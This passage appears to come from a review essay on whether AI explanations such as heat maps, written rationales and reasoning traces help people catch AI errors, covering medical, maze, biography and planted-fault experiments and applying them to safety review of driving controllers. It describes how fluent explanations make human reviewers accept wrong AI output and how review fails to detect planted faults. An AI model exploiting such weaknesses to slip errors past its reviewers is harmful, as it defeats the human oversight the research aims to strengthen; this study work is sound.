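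Experimenters need a group that sees the AI's answer without an explanation. If they compared explained advice only with no advice, they would attribute the answer's effect to the explanation. They also have to report results separately for right and wrong advice, because simply making people more willing to agree with the AI raises their accuracy when it is right and lowers it when it is wrong.

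### Lay people judging moles

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025, since published in *Nature Medicine*), Xu, Hu and colleagues tested heat maps and text in the same experiment. They showed 12 photographs to each of 623 people with no medical background, who had to decide whether each photograph showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a nevus (an ordinary mole). The AI was right about ten of the photographs and wrong about two.

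One group saw only the AI's answer and how confident it was. The other three groups each saw the answer with a different kind of explanation: a GradCAM heat map over the photograph, a set of similar images with the same diagnosis, or a few sentences written by GPT-4V, a language model that can also process images. Everyone judged each photograph with and without the AI's help. The table shows how much the AI's help changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

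| Shown with the photograph | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Answer and heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Answer and similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Answer and text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Most of the harm came from the wrong advice itself, which lowered people's accuracy by 14.6 points even without an explanation. Adding a heat map changed accuracy by less than one point in either direction. Adding text raised accuracy by another 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by another 6.5 when the AI was wrong. Because there were only two possible diagnoses, anyone who answered incorrectly when the AI was wrong had agreed with it. The text therefore made people agree with the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, as the criterion hypothesis predicts.

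The evidence about heat maps is less precise than it looks in the table. Each person saw only two wrong answers, so each group made roughly 300 judgments of wrong advice. After adjusting for differences between participants, Xu and colleagues estimated that wrong advice lowered people's scores by 4.8 points more when it came with text than when the AI gave only its answer, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.3 to 9.3. If the estimate for heat maps is about as uncertain, the experiment can't rule out a harmful or helpful effect of a few points.

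The group given text explanations had the highest overall accuracy only because the AI was usually right. If the effects in the table stayed the same, people would be less accurate with text explanations than with the AI's answer alone once the AI's accuracy fell below about 58 percent. Even above that level, people miss more of the AI's errors when they see text explanations.

People were also poor judges of the text. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and informativeness. When the AI was right but had a low-quality explanation, people did 11.7 points better with text than with a heat map, so they evidently followed the text without assessing it. In one case, the AI mistook a harmless but unusual mole for melanoma, and the text explanation was that its two halves did not match. This is a real warning sign, so a reader without medical training had little reason to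 doubt the explanation.

AI help raised lay people's confidence by about 1.5 percent on average. But when the AI was wrong, text explanations made people's confidence match their accuracy less closely, so they were less likely to notice that they should ask someone else.

### Physicians and the order of advice

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a much harder task. The physicians typed up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 images, drawn from a pool covering 34 skin conditions. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right 11.5 percent of the time. The AI was right in about 79 percent of cases, and its advice raised the physicians' accuracy by 21.5 percentage points on average. The answer alone helped most and text helped least, but the 8.1-point difference between them was not statistically significant.

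Wrong advice hardly lowered the physicians' accuracy, whichever kind of explanation came with it. In Zewe's MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu says that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, while lay people use the AI's explanation to form an opinion.

This is plausible, but the accuracy figures are weak evidence for it, because physicians who are right 11.5 percent of the time have little accuracy to lose. If a physician replaces their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one, accuracy stays the same even though the physician has deferred completely. A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is more informative. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong, and people with more expertise in skin disease were less likely to defer.

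Despite their expertise, the physicians became significantly more confident when the AI's answer came with a heat map or text, but not when they saw the answer alone. Neither explanation made them more accurate than the answer alone did. Text improved the match between their confidence and their accuracy, though it had the opposite effect on lay people. When the AI was wrong, the other explanations, including heat maps, worsened that match for the physicians. An expert reviewing a controller might likewise feel more confident after seeing a heat map without judging the controller any more accurately.

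Radiologists in another experiment also resisted some wrong advice, but this depended on the format of the advice. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues had 101 radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years of experience, diagnose 20 cases each from a short description and a scan. Some worked alone. Others received a diagnosis from GPT-4, either with little or no explanation, with step-by-step reasoning, or as a list of five possibilities with a short justification for each.

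When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it 25 to 31 percent of the time if they saw only the diagnosis, and about 30 percent of the time if they also saw step-by-step reasoning. When GPT-4 instead listed five possible diagnoses and the first was wrong, they followed the first 63 to 80 percent of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and so discourages people from considering other diagnoses.

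Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis, and Spitzer and colleagues credit the reasoning with helping them spot errors. But the advice with reasoning was also right more often, in 80 percent of cases versus 75 percent. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct. It was no longer statistically significant when they looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, though this excluded some of the cases where advice made the most difference. The results fit the idea that experts are harder to mislead, but leave it unclear how much the reasoning helped them.

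The timing of advice may also matter. In the dermatology study, half the participants made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The other half saw the AI's answer first, then reconsidered with it hidden. Xu and colleagues called people deferential if they were right only about cases where the AI was also right. Showing the AI's answer first raised the share of deferential lay people by an average of 8.4 points, which was not significant. Among physicians, the largest rise was 19 points, with text.

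The measure is crude because each person saw only two wrong answers, so a lay participant who guessed at random would miss both a quarter of the time and might count as deferential. Final accuracy was also about the same in both orders, for both lay people and physicians. According to the abstract, showing the AI's answer first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that text increases deference in lay people. Asking reviewers to judge a controller's behaviour before they open its saliency map is still an easy precaution.

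### Text that makes all advice more persuasive

Medical students reacted to written explanations much as lay people did. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues recruited 257 students at a large Chinese teaching hospital, who made 3,855 diagnostic decisions about real clinical cases. For each case, the students gave a probability for each diagnosis, saw advice from GPT-4, and then gave new probabilities. They earned more when their probabilities were more accurate. The advice was right 73.4 percent of the time. The researchers randomly varied whether it came with an explanation and whether it gave one firm diagnosis or a set of probabilities.

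Explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. In another version of the paper, *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (2025), the gain is 6.3 points and the loss 4.9, so the direction of the effects is more certain than their size. Khanna and colleagues give the net benefit as 3.2 points, but a gain of 4.3 in the 73.4 percent of cases where the advice was right and a loss of 4.6 in the rest comes to about 1.9.

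Khanna and colleagues also estimated how reliable the students thought the explained advice was, based on how far they changed their probabilities. The students acted as if the AI were right 88.2 percent of the time when its advice was correct and 79.2 percent of the time when it was incorrect. Both figures are too high, so the students were overconfident in the AI. Khanna and colleagues describe this as uniform inflation, but the nine-point gap suggests that the students gave incorrect advice somewhat less weight.

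Students who were unsure beforehand changed most, gaining 13.8 points from right advice with an explanation and losing 14.4 from wrong advice. Confident students hardly changed. This resembles the difference between lay people and physicians in the dermatology study, and it means explanations most influence the people least able to check them. The students also underestimated by 23 percent how much explanations would sway them.

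One reason for the harm may be that a language model writes equally well about right and wrong answers. Khanna and colleagues contrast their result with earlier research on advice between people, in which explanations of correct answers tended to be richer and helped correct answers spread more than wrong ones. In their medical cases, GPT-4's explanations of right and wrong diagnoses did not differ much in richness, so the writing gave readers few clues about which diagnoses were right.

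Written explanations have similar effects outside medicine. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions after seeing a language model's answers. Explanations made them rely more on the model's answers, both right and wrong, and feel more confident in their own answers. A trade-press article, iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes an experiment in which people screened entries to a competition for social projects. The AI's recommendation alone improved their decisions. Adding a written explanation made them follow the recommendation more often but did not improve their decisions further.

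Even a neutrally worded explanation can make people rely more on AI advice. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned above a certain income. Some saw only a prediction by the language model GPT-4o, and others also saw a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Only the neutral explanation raised reliance significantly above the level for the prediction alone. Reliance tapered off with the extremely persuasive explanation, perhaps because people found its exaggerated language unconvincing.

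None of the explanations in that experiment changed people's average accuracy or how well their confidence matched it. In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. The extra agreement therefore didn't improve accuracy, even though the AI was right about 70 percent of the time.

### Text that helps people judge

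Written explanations can also inform people. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with university students in technical subjects, two on visual puzzles and one on verbal logic. The explanations did not improve accuracy on the puzzles but clearly improved it on the logic questions.

The puzzles were grids of shapes with one panel missing. In the first experiment, 27 students chose an answer, saw the AI's answer, and then saw either a heat map or an explanation by the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They could change their answer after each step. Cohen and colleagues made the heat maps by blacking out small squares of the puzzle, much as Greydanus and colleagues blurred patches of the screen.

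The students' accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 percent when they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8 percent after they saw the explanation. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, hardly changed after the AI's answer, from 3.66 to 3.61, but rose to 3.81 after the explanation. When the AI was wrong, the students were right 33.7 percent of the time both before and after seeing the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy fell from 64.8 to 62.0 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The explanations made the students more confident without making them more accurate, though with only 27 students the experiment could have missed a modest benefit to accuracy.

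The second experiment divided 100 new students into five groups of 20. One group worked without AI and solved 24.6 percent of the puzzles. The other four saw the AI's answer, either alone or with a heat map, text or the AI's probabilities. The AI was right about six of the ten puzzles, and these groups solved between 53.5 and 60.5 percent, with no significant differences among them. When the AI was wrong, students who saw text found the right answer in 13 of 80 judgments (16.2 percent), compared with 30 of 80 (37.5 percent) for those who saw probabilities. The differences between the groups in these cases narrowly missed statistical significance.

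An earlier version of the paper, by Cohen, Feng and Bloch, coined the name "Persuasion Paradox" and claimed that text "substantially" reduced people's ability to recover from AI errors on the puzzles, and that showing probabilities worked significantly better. The revised paper presents these differences only as patterns in the data. The comparison of heat maps with text is also weakened because the heat maps explained a different AI from the one that wrote the text.

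The third experiment gave 80 students, in four groups, ten logic questions of the kind used in American law school entrance exams. The AI answers came from ChatGPT-5 and were again right 60 percent of the time. Students who saw only these answers agreed with 62.5 percent of the right ones and found the correct solution to 27.5 percent of the questions the AI got wrong. With ChatGPT-5's explanations, these figures rose to 89.2 and 47.5 percent. Students who saw these explanations were right 72.5 percent of the time overall, more often than the AI itself, compared with 48.5 percent for students who saw only the answers and 55.5 percent for those given explanations by human experts.

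Agreeing more with the AI can't by itself explain this result, because the students also corrected more of its errors. Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal reasoning is easier to compare with a verbal question than with a grid of shapes. The experiments also differed in the AI model and the quality of the explanations, so they can't establish the cause. Even with the best explanations, the students left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected. They rated their trust at 4.45 out of 5, though trust ratings did not differ significantly between the groups.

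People who can't solve a problem themselves rely more on the explanation. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high school graduates science and mathematics problems from a very difficult Indian entrance exam. The participants, in five groups of 25, judged whether the AI's answers to eight problems were right. Half of the answers were wrong.

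One group saw only the answers. A second also saw the reasoning trace, which is the text that the model, DeepSeek R1, generated while working on the problem, and a third saw a summary of the trace. A fourth group read an argument that the answer was right, which another model wrote afterwards, and the last group read arguments for and against the answer. The table shows how often people accepted right and wrong answers. The last two columns apply the signal detection formulas to these rates, counting the rejection of a wrong answer as a hit.

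| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity, d′ | Criterion, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Argument in favour | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | 0.19 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments truly improve their judgment, but their data support a milder conclusion. People who saw traces or one-sided arguments were more likely to accept answers, but they were also somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who saw only the answer. Summaries, like two-sided arguments, led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than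 the answer alone did.

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was highest, at 47.3 percent, among people who saw no explanation, and ranged from 40.9 to 43.9 percent in the other groups. This measure can fall even when people accept more wrong answers, as long as they also accept enough additional right ones. People who read the one-sided argument accepted 58.0 percent of the wrong answers, compared with 54.2 percent among people who saw only the answer, yet their false trust was lower.

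All these differences are uncertain because each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers. The gap between 54.2 and 58.0 percent is about four judgments, and a difference of 0.4 in d′ could easily be due to chance. Two-sided arguments are still worth testing, because they improved d′ without making people more inclined to accept the AI's answers. A controller's saliency map has no obvious two-sided version, since it doesn't present a case against the controller's action.

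People were poor judges of how useful the explanations were. They found the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83 percent of cases, although a different model had written it afterwards. They found the actual trace helpful in 56.5 percent. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7 percent of the answers and correctly judged whether the answer was right 55.8 percent of the time. When they didn't, they accepted 35.6 percent and judged correctly 66.7 percent of the time.

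### Heat maps and text for the same X-rays

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed comparison of heat maps with text. In its experiment, 85 doctors and medical students judged 80 chest X-rays each. They had learned to read X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. The AI named one finding per image, such as pneumonia, and was right 70 percent of the time. Each participant judged 20 images with the finding alone, 20 with an added GradCAM heat map, 20 with added text, and 20 with both. A model trained on radiologists' reports wrote the text. Participants believed they were using four different AI systems, but the same image classifier made all the predictions.

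Across all images, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four arrangements. But when the AI was wrong, participants were right 6.2 percentage points less often with text alone than with heat maps, and 7.3 points less often than with both. They also agreed with the AI more often with text alone (67.3 percent of the time) than with the other arrangements (63.8 percent on average).

This readiness to agree sometimes helped. When the AI was right but the explanation contained many errors, participants were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with heat maps, because they tended to accept the AI's finding anyway. The certainty they expressed did not differ significantly between kinds of explanation. They took 42.8 seconds per image to decide with text, 39.6 with heat maps and 36.0 with no explanation.

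Heat maps could mislead the clinicians too. Three radiologists rated how clinically correct each explanation was, for instance whether a map highlighted the relevant part of the lung. Accuracy with heat maps fell by 4.9 points when a good map accompanied a wrong AI finding or a poor map accompanied a correct one. When maps and text were good for correct findings and poor for wrong ones, showing both raised accuracy by 6.3 points compared with no explanation and by 4.5 points compared with heat maps alone.

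Participants therefore seem to have used the quality of a map as evidence of whether the AI's answer was right. This is reasonable if wrong answers usually come with odd maps, but not if a system produces sensible maps whatever its answer. Training a driving controller to highlight pedestrians, as Porres and colleagues did, may make it more likely to produce sensible maps even when it is wrong. Kayser and colleagues also did not test whether the maps were faithful, which is different from whether they were clinically correct.

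The clinicians liked text explanations most and heat maps least, but they missed the most errors with text. They thought the AI with heat maps was 17 percent less accurate than the AI with text, although the two were equally accurate.

### How far the results carry over to heat maps

Reviews of many experiments also suggest that explanations usually add little to advice. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier studies) by Schemmer and colleagues. It found that people who saw an AI's prediction often made no better decisions when they also saw an explanation based on rules or on the importance of input features. Saliency maps are explanations of the second kind.

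*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) reports that, in a more recent meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), people and AI working together performed significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone, especially in decision-making. In one example, the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent, and people with the AI 69 percent. This comparison doesn't measure the effect of explanations, so it doesn't show that they caused the loss. It does mean that a human reviewer won't necessarily catch an AI's errors.

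The strongest evidence that explanations persuade people to follow wrong advice comes from experiments with text explanations. Both medical experiments that compared text with heat maps found that text did more harm when the AI was wrong. The puzzle experiments found no significant difference between the two, but they were small. The experiments by Khanna and colleagues and by Marusich and colleagues didn't use heat maps, so they support only a general warning about explanations.

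Text is probably more persuasive than a heat map because it can give a reason for the answer and express certainty, while a heat map only shows a location and leaves the viewer to work out why it matters. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), people became more confident in a language model's answers when its explanations were longer or expressed more certainty, two features that heat maps lack. The longer explanations did not make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

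Heat maps did not help much in these experiments either. They made almost no difference to lay people's accuracy in the dermatology study, and in the puzzles people did no better with them than with the AI's answer alone. Physicians were more confident with heat maps than with the answer alone, but no more accurate. These results are only weak evidence that heat maps cause overreliance or that they help people notice errors.

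The tasks also differed from reviewing a controller. Participants looked at still images or read short cases, then accepted or rejected the AI's answer at their own pace. The AI was wrong in 17 to 50 percent of cases, so they had many chances to learn that it made mistakes. An engineer might watch hours of competent driving before seeing a failure, with a map that changes in every frame. The engineer could become less watchful than the participants were, or could find the maps easier to ignore.

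Engineers often present heat maps with a caption or spoken commentary, such as "the car is braking because it has seen the pedestrian." This turns the picture into an explanation in words, so the findings about text apply more directly. Clinicians in Kayser and colleagues' study did best with text and heat maps together when the explanations' quality matched the AI's correctness. When it didn't, their accuracy with both fell by 3.9 points, which was just short of statistical significance.

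## When explanations do help people catch errors

A student who reads a fluent paragraph about a diagnosis usually can't quickly tell whether it is right. Other explanations are much easier to check. If an AI draws its route out of a maze, anyone can see whether the route goes through a wall. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) built five experiments around this difference in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. These experiments provide the best evidence that explanations can help people reject wrong answers.

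### Mazes with a route to check

The experiments involved 731 online workers. Each maze had one starting point and four possible exits, only one of which was reachable. The mazes were grids of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 cells, so the largest took far more effort to solve. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time, about as often as people working alone in pilot tests.

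One group saw only the AI's suggested exit. A second group also saw the route highlighted on the maze, and this route crossed a wall whenever the AI was wrong. A third group got the route as written directions ("left, up, right") and had to trace it through the maze themselves.

The table compares how readily people accepted wrong suggestions. Vasconcelos and colleagues give estimates that appear to be differences in log-odds, converted here into odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio above 1 favours the highlighted route.

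| Maze | Compared with the highlighted route | Odds ratio for accepting a wrong exit | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Suggestion alone | 1.2 | 0.2 to 8.8 |
| Medium | Suggestion alone | 2.5 | 0.7 to 8.0 |
| Hard | Suggestion alone | 5.7 | 2.4 to 15.8 |
| Medium | Written directions | 5.1 | 1.7 to 16.1 |
| Hard | Written directions | 5.1 | 2.0 to 13.1 |

Odds ratios look more dramatic than differences in percentages. If half the people who saw only the suggestion accepted a wrong exit, an odds ratio of 5.7 would mean that about 15 percent of those who saw the highlighted route did. That is still a large benefit, but it was clear only on the hard mazes, where it appeared again when the comparison was repeated with 114 new people. Overall accuracy on the hard mazes rose too, although Vasconcelos and colleagues had not planned that analysis. Most of the suggestions were right, so accuracy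 would have fallen if people had simply become more suspicious of all of them. The highlighted route therefore probably helped people tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

The written directions contained the same route but worked no better than the suggestion alone on mazes of any size. Unlike the text in the dermatology study, they also did no detectable harm, possibly because a list of turns gives no argument for the answer and so is not very persuasive.

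A smaller, exploratory experiment made the errors even more obvious. On hard mazes, 15 people saw the highlighted route turn blue after it crossed a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong exit. Each person saw about three wrong suggestions, or roughly 45 in total, and a true acceptance rate of up to about 6 percent could easily produce no cases among so few. Another 16 people saw the route stop at the wall, which was not clearly better than ordinary highlighting.

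### Why people check some explanations and not others

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain these results as a trade-off between effort and the benefit of a correct answer. A person can accept the AI's answer, which takes no effort but is sometimes a mistake, solve the problem alone, or check the explanation. People tend to check when checking takes much less effort than solving the problem and a correct answer matters enough to them. An easy maze takes so little effort to solve that a highlighted route saves almost none. Written directions for a hard maze also save little effort, because tracing fifty turns is about as tedious as finding the way out.

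If this is right, people should check more carefully when errors cost them more. The researchers tested this by paying either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer on the hard mazes. The odds of accepting a wrong exit were about 2.5 times as high at 1 cent as at 50 cents. In another experiment, people chose between solving a maze with the suggestion alone for 100 credits and solving one with an explanation for fewer credits. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route on medium-difficulty mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions.

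The theory is harder to apply outside mazes. Before these experiments, the team had registered plans for two others, in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages with the AI's answer highlighted. The researchers saw no large effect and stopped early. They concluded that even their longer passages were too easy to skim, which is plausible, since many participants said they skimmed. But if researchers can decide only afterwards whether a task was hard enough, a failed prediction is weak evidence against the theory.

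The account also suggests that reviewers have little incentive to check a controller that rarely fails. If one suggestion in five is wrong and a correct answer earns 50 cents, checking a suggestion is worth at most 10 cents on average. If one in a thousand is wrong, checking is worth at most a twentieth of a cent. Missing a fault in a car is far more serious than losing 50 cents, but reviewers may lose sight of that after watching hundreds of uneventful clips.

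### Verifying the answer

Fok and Weld (2023) argue more generally, in *In Search of Verifiability*, that an explanation improves a decision to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. They compare the maze to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. A person checking the route doesn't need to know how the AI found it. For a single decision, Fok and Weld therefore consider an explanation's faithfulness less important than whether it makes the answer easy to verify.

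Verification can make even a poor AI useful. In one of their examples, a person who classifies 80 percent of images correctly works with an AI that is right only 10 percent of the time. If the AI's explanations let the person recognise every correct answer, the person can accept those and classify the rest alone. The expected accuracy is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80, or 82 percent, which is better than either alone.

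Fok and Weld tabulate 29 results from earlier studies and ask whether people and AI together did better than either alone. The combination did better in all five cases where they judged that the explanations allowed verification. It did better in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did as well when they saw just the AI's answer and its confidence. Two of the 21 failures involved saliency maps for classifying images. However, Fok and Weld sorted the studies after the results had been published, and another reader might have judged some of the explanations differently.

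Their argument also explains why highlighting works for some questions and not for others. If the question is where Albert Einstein was born, and the AI highlights a sentence from a reliable encyclopedia that names Ulm, that sentence settles the question. Now suppose the AI judges a film review to be positive and highlights the words praising the special effects, but the review goes on to call the film terrible. The highlighted words are a credible reason for the wrong answer, and the reader can't tell from them that it is wrong.

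An odd explanation doesn't prove the answer wrong, either. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor should be concerned, but the patient may still have cancer. The doctor then has to make the diagnosis from scratch, so the explanation is useful only as a warning.

An explanation may also let people check one claim but not a related one. A route drawn through a wall shows that the route is wrong, but not that the maze has no way out. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three usable exits, where the AI has to name the nearest. Drawing the route to its chosen exit would prove that a person can get there, but not that the other exits are farther away. They predict that the explanation would help only if it showed the shortest route to each exit, but they did not test this.

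### When the reader is unsure of the answer

*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) tested word highlighting on decisions that ranged from obvious to ambiguous. In the study, 200 people read short biographies and decide whether each described a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. Everyone saw an AI's answer, and 97 of them also saw highlights, similar to saliency maps, that showed which words had counted most for and against that answer.

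The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI. If a is the share who chose the most popular answer, then

difficulty = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8

The score is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when people's answers are spread evenly across the five professions. If 60 percent choose the same answer, it is 0.5. The 14 biographies the AI got wrong had scores from 0.10 to 0.66.

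On the easiest biographies, people accepted wrong answers less often when they saw the highlights, but this advantage shrank as the decisions became harder. In the fitted model, the odds of accepting a wrong answer at a difficulty of 0 were about three times as high without highlights as with them. At 0.5 the odds were about equal, and beyond that, people with highlights agreed with the wrong AI slightly more often. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who are unsure of the answer have nothing to check the AI against.

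The maze experiments, where explanations helped most on hard problems, involved a different kind of difficulty from the biographies. Hard mazes take a long time to solve, but crossing a wall is clearly an error. Biographies are hard when they fit more than one profession, and these take no longer to read than easy ones. Explanations seem to help most when finding the answer is laborious and recognising an error is easy.

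The biography results are only suggestive. The change in agreement as difficulty varied was barely statistically significant, and the matching change in accuracy was not significant. Even on easy biographies, highlights undid only part of the harm from wrong advice, and people still chose the AI's wrong answers more often than they did without AI.

Showing people the underlying evidence lets them check an answer against it. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people assessed an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, such as whether a windmill can ever generate the energy it took to build. They could open two source documents for each claim in the same window. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and the third saw the verdict and a certainty score with no explanation. For each claim, participants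 chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

People said they had used the documents in 67.8 percent of their decisions, more than any other source of information. Only three people never opened a document. Of those given no explanation, 83 percent opened every document, compared with 55 and 57 percent in the other two groups. A written explanation seems to have replaced some of the checking.

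Yet the explanations did not significantly change how often people used wrong verdicts. The rates were 32 percent with uncertainty explanations, 39 percent with verdict explanations and 36 percent with neither. If choosing more research counts as flagging an error, sensitivity (d′) is about 1.0 in all three groups. Warren and colleagues favour the interpretation that evidence protects people from persuasive text, and the result fits it. But everyone in the experiment could open the evidence, so the result can't show how people would have done without that access.

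### Making people think first

Another approach is to change when people see the AI's answer. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing, because they interrupt the habit of accepting an answer without thought. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them by showing people a photograph of a meal and asking them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. The AI identified that ingredient correctly 75 percent of the time and explained its suggested replacements. Some people had to decide before they saw its suggestion and could then change their minds, some had to click a button to see it, and some had to wait 30 seconds.

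The figures below are for identifying the right ingredient, from the 199 people in the analysis.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with a forcing measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing measures more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, though people still did much worse than those who never saw its advice. Overall accuracy barely changed, because people also benefited less from good advice. The figures imply that when the AI was right, accuracy was about 72 percent with the plain explanation and 67 percent with forcing. At least part of the effect therefore came from people rejecting the AI's advice more readily, whether it was right or wrong. Catching more errors while losing some of the benefit of good advice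 may be a good trade in a safety review.

Experts who record their own assessment before seeing an AI's may hardly use the AI at all. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's assessment immediately, and eight had to record their own first. The eight reported 65 percent of the findings the AI had flagged, compared with 71 percent for the eleven. On findings where experts usually agree, the eight were less accurate than the eleven when the AI was right (94 against 96 percent) and more accurate when it was wrong (66 against 62 percent). With so few radiologists, these differences are uncertain.

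The radiologists who committed to a judgment before seeing the AI's assessment changed only 70 of their 10,560 judgments afterward. They felt that the AI slowed them down, although the average time per image was almost the same in both groups, at just over three minutes. Committing first protected them from bad advice, but largely because they stopped listening to any advice. In the dermatology study, committing first made little difference to final accuracy.

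Other results are mixed. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that a forced ten-second pause after the AI's recommendation improved decisions when people's trust was high. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an earlier experiment with 373 people in which three forcing measures failed to reduce the influence of biased advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, especially among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. A pause gives people time to think but no new information, so it should help only those who are able and willing to work out the answer.

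Showing people an opposing case adds information. In *Dissenting Explanations*, people trying to spot fake reviews relied less on wrong predictions when they also saw an explanation for the opposite answer, and their overall accuracy did not fall. Palod and colleagues also found a modest benefit from two-sided arguments in their experiment.

### What a person can check on one road scene

None of these experiments used heat maps of traffic scenes, and Vasconcelos and colleagues explicitly leave open whether their theory extends to highlighted patches of an image. Any conclusions about driving from these results are therefore inferences.

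Suppose a car slows down as it approaches a crossing where a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb, but the heat map is bright over the painted stripes and dark over the pedestrian. An engineer already knows that the pedestrian matters and, as with the easy biographies, can check the explanation against a known answer. The map can reveal that the controller may have ignored the pedestrian, even though its driving looked fine. A reinforcement learning agent that relied on a hint pixel had a similar fault, which was visible on its map.

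The engineer still has to test the suspicion in a simulator, because when a controller has memory, the map can fail to highlight a pedestrian who affected the braking.

Suppose the map is bright over the pedestrian, as the engineer would hope. The car may still have chosen an unsafe speed, just as the highlighted praise in the film review may be relevant even when the decision is wrong. Say the pedestrian is 18 metres away, and the car takes half a second to start braking and then slows by 6 metres per second each second. It needs about 13 metres to stop from 36 km/h and about 23 metres from 50 km/h, so it would stop in time only at the lower speed. The bright patch could look the same in both cases, because the map contains no distance, no speed and no correct answer to compare with the controller's choice.

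A display more like the highlighted maze route would draw the car's planned path and stopping point over the measured positions of other road users. An engineer could then see at a glance whether the path ran through a pedestrian. But the display couldn't confirm that a path was safe, since the sensors might have missed someone in the way.

Before seeing an ordinary heat map, reviewers could mark the objects that ought to affect the car's next action and write down what the car should do. They could then compare the map with their own answer instead of finding reasons why the bright areas make sense. The radiologists' experience suggests that reviewers who find a mismatch should also have to test it before dismissing it.

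## Experiments with specialists looking for planted faults

Developers and safety assessors study a controller's maps before anyone rides in the car, and they know more about neural networks than most of the people who judged moles or solved mazes. Their task also differs, because an assessor accepts or rejects a whole system, perhaps without ever having seen it fail, rather than one piece of AI advice at a time.

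Planted-fault experiments imitate the decision about whether a model is fit for use. Researchers put a defect into a model on purpose, check that it affects the output, and ask people to make that decision. Because the researchers know the fault is there, they can count how many reviewers miss it, which they couldn't do reliably if they didn't know what faults the model had. If they also include a sound model, they can count false alarms, and if some people work without explanations, they can measure what the explanations add. Few experiments do all of this. The main planted-fault experiments date from 2019 to 2022 and used image classifiers or tables of data.

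### Quality testers and dog classifiers

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted faults in a network's training data, its weights and the images it received. They first checked whether the maps showed the faults. In one test, they trained a network to tell birds from dogs, with every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. When given only the backgrounds, the network still gave the matching answer 97 percent of the time, and the maps correctly highlighted the background. In another test, they gave 10 percent of the training images the wrong label. The maps for those images looked much like maps from a network trained with the right labels, so they did not reveal the fault.

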